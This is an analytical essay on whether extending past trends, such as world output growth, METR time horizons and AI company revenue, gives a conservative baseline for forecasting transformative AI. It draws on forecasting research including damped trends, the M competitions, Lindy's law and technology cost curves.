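# Is Trend Extrapolation a Conservative Baseline for Forecasting Transformative AI?

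## What does it mean to call a trend forecast conservative?

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. In recent years it has become a common way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), describes it more loosely as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related idea, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. The two overlap enough that *Timelines to Transformative AI* treats forecasts of other kinds of advanced AI as evidence about transformative AI.

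Forecasters disagree about which trend a conservative forecast should extend. Some extend current AI trends, find that they lead to transformative AI soon, and conclude that an early date is the cautious forecast. Others say the cautious forecast is that the world economy will keep growing at 2 or 3% a year.

One forecaster might work from economic output. The usual measure for the whole world is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a trend to output per person from 1950 to 2024, finds growth of 2.07% a year, and extends the line to 2100. At that rate, average income doubles about every 34 years and in 2100 is roughly 4.7 times its 2024 level. That is a large increase, but people alive today have already seen this kind of change.

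Another forecaster, who also claims to assume nothing unusual, extrapolates from AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Schubert (2026) reports in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the horizon has been doubling every three months. If that continues, a horizon of one working day will grow to a working month in a little over a year and to a working year in two.

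Both cannot be right for long, and AI companies' revenue makes the clash easy to see because its units are dollars. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, which reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. GWP is about $111 trillion, as a commenter pointed out under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, and it grew 3.2% a year from 2010 to 2019. Extend both lines and AI companies take in about three-quarters of world output by the end of 2031, and three times all of it a year later. At least one of the trends has to break. (The revenue forecasters admit there is "something silly" about the exercise, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. They give it some weight anyway, because AI could in principle do everything.)

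Each forecaster wants their own forecast to be the baseline, the one a person starts from, because anyone who disagrees with it then has to do most of the explaining. Karnofsky's example is a founder who announces that her startup will be the next Google. Almost no startups achieve that, so a sensible listener starts from long odds and asks what makes this one different.

A no-surprises forecast assumes that present trends continue, with no sudden break up or down. The idea is much older than the AI debate. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener built a "surprise-free" projection, one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". Even the least surprising future may be unlikely, just as seven is the most likely total on two dice but comes up only one time in six. A surprise-free future could also be eventful. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations likely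 by the end of the century included home computers and pocket phones, as well as human hibernation, artificial moons and programmed dreams.

Trends also reflect past inventions. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that it may have taken all of those inventions just to keep growth at 2%. In AI, researchers likewise keep finding ways around shortages of training data, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, and nobody knows how long they can continue. So a forecaster who extends a trend, even one who expects no surprises, is assuming that breakthroughs will continue at about the usual rate.

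### Exponential and superexponential growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that starts at *x*₀ and grows at rate *g* each year equals *x*₀(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. Its doubling time in years is constant, at roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth, so a quantity growing 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time, so doubling times shrink.

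In the table, two quantities start at 1 and take 24 years to double. The exponential one keeps doubling every 24 years, while each doubling of the superexponential one takes half as long as the one before.

| Size | Exponential: year reached | Yearly growth during that doubling | Superexponential: year reached | Yearly growth during that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 24 | 3% | 24 | 3% |
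| 4 | 48 | 3% | 36 | 6% |
| 8 | 72 | 3% | 42 | 12% |
| 16 | 96 | 3% | 45 | 26% |
| 32 | 120 | 3% | 46.5 | 59% |

The columns match exactly for the first 24 years, so a forecaster with only those years of data could not tell which process was at work. By year 45 the superexponential quantity has grown sixteenfold and the exponential one not quite fourfold. The superexponential quantity grows at 59% a year during its next doubling. If it were world output, that would be well above the 30% a year at which forecasters start to call growth explosive. Its doubling times (24 years, then 12, then 6 and so on) never add up to more than 48 years, so the formula gives an infinite quantity at year 48. No real economy can reach infinite output, and any real process that follows such a curve has to leave it before then.

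Forecasters usually plot data like these on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log *x* = log *x*₀ + *t* · log(1 + *g*), so constant percentage growth appears as a straight line with slope log(1 + *g*), and faster growth as a steeper line. Superexponential growth curves upward, and a slowdown bends the line towards the horizontal.

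AI forecasters often appeal to straight lines on graphs. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that expecting AI to be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". METR's Joel Becker, in *Straight lines on graphs*, says that most people are suspicious of this intuition until extrapolation has outperformed their own guesses a few times. But 150 years of American income growth at 2% also makes a very straight line on a logarithmic chart, so we can't choose which line to extend by straightness alone.

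### Three senses of "conservative"

A forecast is conservative in size if it predicts little change from today. It is conservative in direction if it is more likely to be too low than too high, and conservative in method if it stays close to what past evidence supports.

People often confuse these meanings, and forecasting specialists have done so too. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) began with the idea that a conservative forecaster, when uncertain, reduces the amount of change in the forecast. They dropped it because it contradicted itself when the evidence favours a large change. In their example, a poor country has just made big cuts in its barriers to trade and investment. Lowering its growth forecast would not be conservative, because economists have good reason to expect faster growth. The paper instead defines a conservative forecast as one that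 is "consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past". In the terms above, this definition concerns method rather than size. A published reply, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, accepted several of their principles but objected that the term "conservative" may lead to misunderstandings.

A forecast can be conservative in one sense and not in others. Suppose a city of a million people had 1,000 new infections this week, and the weekly number has doubled every week for the past two months. An official who forecasts 1,000 new infections a week for the next month is conservative in size, because the forecast assumes no change. But the forecast is almost sure to prove too low, so it isn't conservative in direction. It also ignores two months of data and everything doctors know about contagion, so it isn't conservative in method. An official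 who forecasts 16,000 new infections in the fourth week predicts a drastic change but has the better claim to caution. Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI*, also by Karnofsky, compares AI forecasting to using infection trends to predict overfull hospitals while the wards still have empty beds.

If the same doubling continued, though, total infections would pass one million, the city's entire population, in the ninth week from now. Well before then, the disease starts to run out of people to infect, and the curve flattens into an S-shape (a sigmoid). A forecaster who knows the size of the city can cautiously extend the doubling for four weeks, but extending it for ten would be reckless and no longer conservative in method.

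Much of the disagreement over who is being conservative comes from people using the word for different things. The forecaster who extends GWP is conservative in size, and can also claim to be conservative in method because the trend has a long and steady record. The forecaster who extends AI capability predicts enormous change and does not claim to be conservative in size. Schubert uses "epistemically conservative" to mean preferring clear empirical trends to hunches and fragile chains of argument, which is a claim about method. Other writers add a claim about direction. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that a forecaster who only extrapolates from what AI can do now will badly underestimate its future impact, because most of the economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform.

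### The argument, premise by premise

The case for AI trends as the conservative baseline needs more than a definition. Laid out in full, it goes like this:

1. AI trends, extended without surprises, reach transformative AI soon.
2. Extending trends is the method that past evidence best supports.
3. The change predicted is not out of line with the long history of world output.
4. Surprises are at least as likely to speed progress up as to slow it down.

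Rapid change is therefore the baseline, and people who expect less carry the burden of argument.

AI trends could continue for years without leading to transformative AI if any of three doubts is serious enough. The first is whether the trends measure the right thing. METR's test problems are unusually well defined, as Schubert concedes, and ordinary jobs are messier. Becker suspects that the tasks METR tests increasingly resemble the tasks on which companies train their models, in which case the measured progress is real but covers an increasingly narrow range of work. The second is that there is no agreed level at which a trend reaches transformative AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* admits that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. The third is whether more capable AI will greatly increase economic output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects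 "weak links", the steps in production that machines can't yet do, to hold back the rest. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), weak links account for most of the gap between economists whose papers have output 4% higher by 2040 and AI researchers who expect large effects on growth within decades or even years.

The claim that evidence favours extending trends would be wrong if people who extended trends over comparable spans did worse than people who modelled causes or predicted no change. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, thinks the claim fails even without checking that record, because a trend with no causal account behind it is "mysticism". Bouchard's example is a driver who presses the accelerator but, knowing something about cars, does not conclude that the car will pass the speed of light. Alexander would partly agree, since he says the best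 way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. When that understanding runs out, he falls back on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. For AI, counting from 2019, the rule gives roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of a break within two.

A more awkward problem with the appeal to method is that GWP growth is also a trend, and a far longer one, so evidence for extending trends supports extending both. Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to use the longest series of valid and relevant data, and to modify a trend when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The first part of that advice seems to support the economist, but output since 1950 may not be relevant data for a world with AI.

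Two centuries of economic growth at a few percent a year make explosive growth look unprecedented. Karnofsky responds that growth has mostly sped up over the whole of economic history. He cites a projection of that longer record in which explosive growth begins between 2043 and 2065, but warns against putting much weight on it. The argument fails if the past two centuries are a better guide to future growth than the millennia before them, or if the older data show a few separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate, rather than continuing acceleration. Karnofsky grants that this is an open debate.

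A trend forecast is conservative in direction only if surprises are more likely to speed up AI progress than to slow it down. Even odds would make the forecast balanced, and evidence that slowdowns are more likely would defeat the claim that it is conservative. The main candidate for a speed-up is AI research feedback, in which AI accelerates the research that produces better AI. Shortages of chips, power and data could slow progress, as could government intervention, a possibility Schubert takes seriously. The size of the surprises matters as well as their odds. If the trend points to a date five years away, good luck can bring that date forward by at most five years, while bad luck can delay it by decades. Even if speed-ups and slowdowns were equally likely, the average arrival would therefore be later than the trend date.

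If one premise fails, the rest of the argument may still hold. If AI trends do not lead to transformative AI, there is no forecast to defend. But if surprises are more likely to delay transformative AI than to hasten it, the forecast is no longer conservative in direction, though it may still be conservative in method. Someone who accepts all four premises can still think that transformative AI will probably not arrive on the trend date, because the best single projection to start from may have less than an even chance of coming true, as with Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free world.

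## How do forecasters choose a baseline?

Extending a trend is one way to get a baseline, but there are simpler ways. People who forecast sales, prices and weather use several other methods and have spent decades checking which work. To see how the main methods differ, suppose a bicycle shop sold 100, 108, 121, 129, 142 and 150 bicycles in its first six years, and the owner wants to forecast sales for the next ten.

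The easiest baseline is no change. The shop sold 150 bicycles last year, so the forecast is 150 for every future year. Another baseline is the historical average, which is 125 across all six years. That is a poor forecast for a growing shop, though the same method works well for July rainfall, which varies a lot from year to year but has little trend.

The owner could also set aside the shop's own history and look at a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Suppose 20 similar shops each once sold about 150 bicycles a year, and their sales then grew 2% a year on average. The baseline is then 153 bicycles next year and 183 in the tenth year. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline is a frequency. If 5 of the 20 shops later opened a second branch, the owner starts from a 25% chance of doing the same.

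The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this approach the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which works from the details of the case. A reference page, *inside outside view*, gives the example of someone who can do a fifth of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. But their earlier projects all finished just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, so the outside view estimate is 30 days. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the idea into a procedure for forecasting their costs. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar exercise, in which the US Congress's research service found that few if any high-speed railways around the world had earned back what they cost to build and run, a discouraging baseline for the line planned in California.

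The owner can extend the trend by drawing a straight line through the first and last observations, which *Introduction to Forecasting* calls the drift method. If *y*₁ is the first of *n* observations and *y*ₙ the last, the forecast for *h* years ahead is *y*ₙ + *h*(*y*ₙ − *y*₁)/(*n* − 1). The shop's sales rose by 50 over five years, or 10 a year, so the forecast is 160 for next year and 250 for ten years ahead.

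A damped trend starts from the same growth but shrinks it by a constant factor each period. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, write the forecast for *h* periods ahead as

ŷ(*h*) = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) · *b*

where ℓ is the current level, *b* is the current growth per period, and φ (the Greek letter phi) is a number between 0 and 1. In practice, software estimates ℓ and *b* by averaging past data with more weight on recent periods. For the shop, 150 and 10 will do. If φ is 0.8, sales grow by 8 next year, then by 6.4, then by 5.1. The sum in brackets never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 here, so the forecast never passes 190. Setting φ to 1 gives the extended trend and setting it to 0 gives no change, so the damped trend covers everything between them.

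| Baseline | Next year | Third year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| No change | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Reference class (2% a year) | 153 | 159 | 183 |
| Damped trend (φ = 0.8) | 158 | 169.5 | 186 |
| Extended trend | 160 | 180 | 250 |

The damped and extended trends almost agree about next year and are far apart by the tenth.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, a forecaster can damp the trend in its logarithm, so that the percentage growth rate fades. Undamped, the AI time horizon would grow from a working day to a working year in two years. With a damping factor φ of 0.8 a year, this would take a little over three years. With φ at 0.5, the horizon would level off at 16 working days, short of a working month. Calling a forecast a "damped trend" therefore conveys very little without the value of φ, which a few years of data are not enough to estimate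 well.

### Scoring a forecast against a baseline

A skill score measures how much better a forecast did than a standard one. The standard forecast usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, according to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters. An example is the average temperature for the date. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives the general formula:

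skill = (*A*_f − *A*_r) / (*A*_p − *A*_r)

Here *A*_f is the accuracy of the forecast, *A*_r that of the reference forecast (the baseline) and *A*_p that of a perfect forecast. If accuracy is measured by error, a perfect forecast has an error of zero and the formula becomes 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error). A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

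Say the shop sells 174 bicycles in the third year. The extended trend missed by 6 and the no-change forecast missed by 24, so the extended trend's skill relative to no change is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. But the damped trend missed by only 4.5, and using it as the baseline lowers the extended trend's skill to about −0.3. A skill score therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

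One year of results also proves nothing, and skill scores are misleading in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters, so the true skill of one relative to the other is zero. If each makes *N* forecasts scored by squared error, the expected skill score is −2/(*N* − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two forecasters' accuracy instead.

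### What the forecasting competitions found

The largest tests of these methods are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started. Contestants receive the early part of many real time series and forecast the rest, which the organisers hold back. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the first competition, which compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and countries. The third competition used 3,003 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports the fourth, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series.

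Simple methods did surprisingly well. In the first competition, simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data had the lowest percentage error overall. This method takes a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones, and projects it forward as a flat line. The Theta method, which won the third competition, combined a flat forecast of this kind with a straight trend line. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) argue that builders of complex methods wrongly assumed that the model that best fitted past data would also forecast best, and that past patterns would repeat exactly.

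That lesson has weakened since. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the fourth competition, and Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos note that neural networks now forecast well when they have enormous amounts of data. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that machine-learning methods trained on one series at a time still did worse than Theta or damped smoothing. Someone forecasting world output or AI progress has only one series or a handful.

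Damped trends have a good record too. Gardner and McKenzie introduced them in 1985 and found them more accurate than undamped trends on the first competition's series, especially at long range. Undamped trends tend to forecast too much growth, increasingly so further ahead, according to the textbook chapter *Trend methods*. When Gardner (2015) forecast demand for an inventory system, the straight trend consistently overestimated it. The damped trend let managers hold 7% less stock, worth $30 million, than they had with their earlier flat forecasts.

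In 2009 Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped trend to all 3,003 series from the third competition, using a computer to find the best φ for each. The best fit had some damping in 84% of the series, or 70% with a different way of setting the starting values. For yearly series the figures were 71% and 57%, so a large minority of yearly trends fitted best with no damping. No change was almost never the best fit. Yet *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) points out that few methods beat no change on the yearly series of the fourth competition. The two results come from different data, but they illustrate how a trend can be clear in past data and still be hard to use to improve a forecast.

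The competitions give good reason to distrust undamped trends in general, but they don't establish what φ should be for AI. MOFC's *M1 competition*, a summary by the organisers, lists among the main findings that a method's accuracy depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Forecasts in the first and third competitions ran six years ahead on yearly data, eight quarters on quarterly data and 18 months on monthly data. A forecast of AI in 2031 is within that range, but a forecast of world output in 2100 is far outside it. The contest series were also mostly ordinary business, economic and population figures, few of which grow fourfold a year, as AI companies' revenue has. For a series growing that fast, a forecast of no change would be far too low even one year out.

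### When damping is conservative

Armstrong, Green and Graefe's *Golden rule of forecasting* turns such findings into advice. It defines a conservative forecast as one consistent with everything known about the past and present, so it recommends damping trends under certain conditions rather than in every case. Its guidelines call for damping when the series is unstable, when known causes push against the trend, when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data, or when the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions.

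Damping a trend is not always conservative. Moore's law, stated as computer performance doubling about every two years, had held for more than half a century when the paper appeared, and the authors expected its causes to persist. They wrote that a forecast of slower progress would not be conservative without strong evidence that those causes had changed. Damping would also not be conservative if an important change, such as a much better product, was about to speed up the trend.

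The paper reviews experiments that compared each guideline with a less conservative method. Of the 105 papers it found, 102 supported the guidelines, and following a single guideline reduced forecast error by 31% on average. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), a follow-up, restates this result as an increase in error of about 44% from breaking one guideline.

The evidence on trends is thinner than those totals suggest. Damping the trend in unstable series cut error by 12% on average across eight papers, and improved accuracy in seven of them. Ignoring the trend when known causes opposed it cut error by 31%, but that figure comes from one paper. The 43% reduction for forecasts that reach further than the data also comes from a single paper, which did not test damping. In that paper, averaging the growth of similar drugs improved forecasts of new drugs' first-year sales from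 13 weeks of data, so the result is evidence for reference classes. The authors found no experiments on two other guidelines, using the longest relevant series and damping short-term trends towards long-term ones, and defend both by logic.

Those two untested guidelines would most help someone who extends the economy's trend. AI forecasters would rather cite the exception for Moore's law, but AI's recent trends are much younger than Moore's law was in 2015, and people disagree about what drives them. The economic trend is old enough, but whether it deserves the exception depends on whether AI is the kind of important change that speeds a trend up, which is the question in dispute. *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), another reply to the paper, raises a related concern about how a rule that mainly extrapolates from the present should handle highly improbable events.

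### Lindy's law

Forecasters fall back on Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance (about 78%) of lasting at least two more years, and about a 22% chance of ending sooner.

The formula assumes that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random point in its duration and has no idea beforehand how long such trends usually last. If the trend has lasted *T* years so far and will last *L* years in all, the fraction already past, *T*/*L*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts another *t* years if *L* is at least *T* + *t*, which means that *T*/*L* is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

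The rule that a trend will last as long again is true only of the median, though people often state it as an average. A seven-year trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years, a 10% chance of lasting at least 63 more, and a 1% chance of lasting almost 700 more. These probabilities shrink so slowly that the mean is infinite. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about four months to 133 years, a range so wide that the rule mostly expresses ignorance about when the trend will end.

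Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in May 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post that gave the figures of seven years and 22%. He was answering people who say only that every exponential eventually flattens. The rule works well against this argument, because the fact that exponentials eventually flatten is not enough reason to expect one to flatten in the next year or two. Alexander's examples include United Nations forecasters, who kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off while the rates kept falling.

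The rule is less reliable as a forecast of AI because its result depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander concedes that the starting date of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Counting from 2017, his date for the early language model GPT-1, gives an 18% chance of a break within two years. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook. Counting from 2010 gives an 11% chance. If the trend that matters is a faster pace that began only two years ago, the chance is 50%.

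The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Alexander explains the rule with a walker who passes a geyser and reads on a sign when it last erupted. The walker's arrival has nothing to do with the geyser, but people started forecasting AI in large numbers because the trend had become spectacular. If people tend to notice trends late, the rule overestimates how much longer those trends will last. The 22% chance of a break also includes the chance that AI progress speeds up.

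Alexander asks why people who treat AI as a black box don't use Lindy's law as their default. Some of them could reply that they do, but that they apply it to the economy. The law applies just as well to world output. Output per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1950, which gives that trend a 92% chance of lasting seven more years, compared with 50% for the AI trend.

### Getting the answer you want

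Forecasters can usually find a respectable baseline that supports the conclusion they prefer. For example, they might ask whether AI will make the world economy grow several times faster. If they compare AI to the great inventions of the past 150 years, the answer seems to be no, because American growth stayed at about 2% through all of them. They could instead compare it to changes in how people produce most of what they need. The only two in that class are agriculture and industry, and growth sped up after both, which suggests that AI would speed it up too. But grouping AI with the industrial revolution already assumes that it will be transformative, just as grouping it with the internet assumes that it won't be. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* lists other possible reference classes, including biological evolution and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

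Forecasters can also change the result by choosing a different starting date for the data. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study in which a model predicted rising fertility when given five years of data and falling fertility when given 30. They also criticise US government scientists who used five years of data to forecast a strong, lasting reversal in the number of polar bears.

Forecasters also have to choose what to plot. Road deaths tend to rise as people drive more and fall as cars and roads get safer, so total deaths could go either way. A forecaster can instead extend miles driven and deaths per mile separately and multiply the results. When Armstrong and two colleagues split twelve yearly series in this way, including accidents, airline revenues and computer sales, they cut error by 64% for the nine series that met conditions they had set out. This is only one paper, but it shows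 that evidence can guide the choice of what to plot. AI forecasters plot computing power, test scores, time horizons, revenue and world output, and get very different dates for transformative AI.

### The argument over "outside view"

Forecasters often defend their choice of baseline by calling it the outside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that they should stop using the phrase. He says it originally meant reference class forecasting, and the evidence in its favour is evidence for that method. People now also use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for supposed biases, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and the rest gain credibility from evidence for a different method. One well-known model of AI timelines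 is on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views.

He thinks the lack of any past AI takeoff is a reason to trust the outside view less, because reference classes work best when there are many past cases. He opens with a remark he once heard that draws the opposite conclusion, that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI take off.

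Some readers disagreed. One said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their forecasts, and that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody proposes giving up those words. Another saw a real difference between Kokotajlo's lists, since the outside methods involve looking for patterns and the inside methods involve looking for mechanisms. That seems right, but the distinction doesn't help anyone choose between baselines such as "World output will keep growing at 3%" and "the time horizon will keep doubling". Both extend a pattern, so both are outside views in this broad sense. Kokotajlo advises naming the method and then arguing for it, for instance by saying that trends in AI performance bear more directly on AI timelines than trends in world output do.

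### What makes one baseline better than another?

The best reason to prefer a baseline is that it has beaten simpler ones at forecasting similar quantities over a similar span, when tested on data that nobody had used to build it. By that standard, the damped trend deserves its good reputation for forecasting sales and inventories a few years ahead. A baseline is also better if its author could have chosen it before knowing what it would predict, and if small changes to it don't greatly change the forecast. If moving the starting date by two years moves the forecast by twenty, the forecast depends mostly on the starting date. Knowledge of causes also helps in choosing a baseline. For example, an epidemic's growth must slow as it runs out of people to infect.

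When several baselines pass, the usual advice is to combine them. In the M competitions, combined forecasts were on average more accurate than the methods that went into them. But averaging works badly when the outcome is likely to be close to one baseline or another and unlikely to fall in between. Wheatcroft's example is Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone whose eruptions tend to follow either a short wait or a long one, so an eruption is unlikely at the average wait. Similarly, a forecaster unsure whether growth will be 3% or 30% shouldn't predict 16.5%, which neither baseline supports. It makes more sense to give each rate a probability.

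Forecasters can't yet apply the best test, a skill score, to predictions of transformative AI, because it hasn't happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. Forecasters can, however, score nearer-term predictions, such as those of next year's time horizon or AI revenue, and past trend forecasts for other technologies and for economies.

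## How often have trends held in technology and economics?

Technology costs have usually followed their trends closely enough for useful forecasts about a decade ahead, but countries that grow unusually fast have seldom kept it up for long. Much of the evidence on technology comes from hindcasting, in which a researcher makes a forecast using only the data up to a past date and compares it with what happened next.

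### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested six formulas. The best known is Moore's law, which in its general form means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. In symbols, with *t* for years and *x* for total production to date:

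Moore: cost = *c*·e^(−*at*)

Wright: cost = *k*·*x*^(−*w*)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If *x* grows as e^(*gt*), the two formulas become the same, with *w* equal to *a*/*g*. Their forecasts differ only when production departs from exponential growth, and the data contained too few such cases to separate them. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too. A formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their final comparison.

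Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. A shock is permanent in this model, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the whole future path. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average past rate, which is the drift method applied to logarithms. If the forecaster has *m* yearly changes to learn from and a typical shock has size *K*, the typical error *h* years ahead is

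*K* · √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* under the square root comes from accumulated shocks. The *h*²/*m* comes from error in estimating the trend's slope, and it is the larger term when a long forecast is based on a short record. Farmer and Lafond estimate *K* at 0.15 for solar panels. At that value, a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if it were based on five yearly changes, and by a factor of 1.7 if it were based on 33. For a twenty-year forecast, the factors are 4.5 and 2.3.

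"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tested a model that extends past cost trends, using it to make 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this. These results are decent evidence that extending a cost trend for a decade gives a balanced forecast, but not that it gives a conservative one, which would tend to underestimate progress.

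Faster trends were also less steady. Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters as large as the typical yearly improvement, so anyone extending a very fast trend should allow for very large errors. Sometimes progress is faster than the trend implied. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that space launch costs have followed Wright's law, with a shift to faster progress around 2010. Nagy and colleagues note that information technology has improved superexponentially over long periods, so a forecast that assumed a constant rate would eventually have been too pessimistic.

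### Solar power and the cautious experts

Energy forecasters have more often underestimated progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues tested expert forecasts and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The laws' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

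The experts and the trend extrapolations both still underestimated how fast costs would fall. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work, the central forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. The likely reason is that government policies and market changes affected the whole energy sector at once. If so, the five misses are closer to one independent error than to five, and they are weaker evidence about technology in general.

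Some experts missed by much more. Energy models assumed that solar costs would fall 2.6% a year, but they fell about 15%, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Experts expected truck batteries to cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050, but *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that market prices reached that level in 2024. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast.

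The International Energy Agency (IEA) became famous for underestimating solar installations. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that plots the agency's successive forecasts. Each forecast starts from the latest, higher figure and then holds yearly installations roughly constant, while actual installations kept climbing. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* recounts that the private research firm BloombergNEF also had to raise its forecast of new solar for 2021, from 124 to 157 gigawatts in its 2019 forecast to between 160 and 209 gigawatts later. The IEA did much better with total energy demand, which grows slowly. A study of its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate.

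The IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new solar in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). This would be the first fall in over a decade. The main cause is China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar in 2025 and then made producers sell their power at market prices. BloombergNEF expects installations there to drop 37%. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) also cites a glut of midday power, which has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. The IEA deserves some credit this time, since it had predicted a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

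An exponential forecast of solar output would have been wrong in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond calculated one as an illustration. Solar energy had grown 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy, so at the same pace it would supply 20% by 2027. Electricity generation uses only about 40% of the world's energy, so solar would have to provide about half of all electricity, and it is nowhere near that. (They did warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.)

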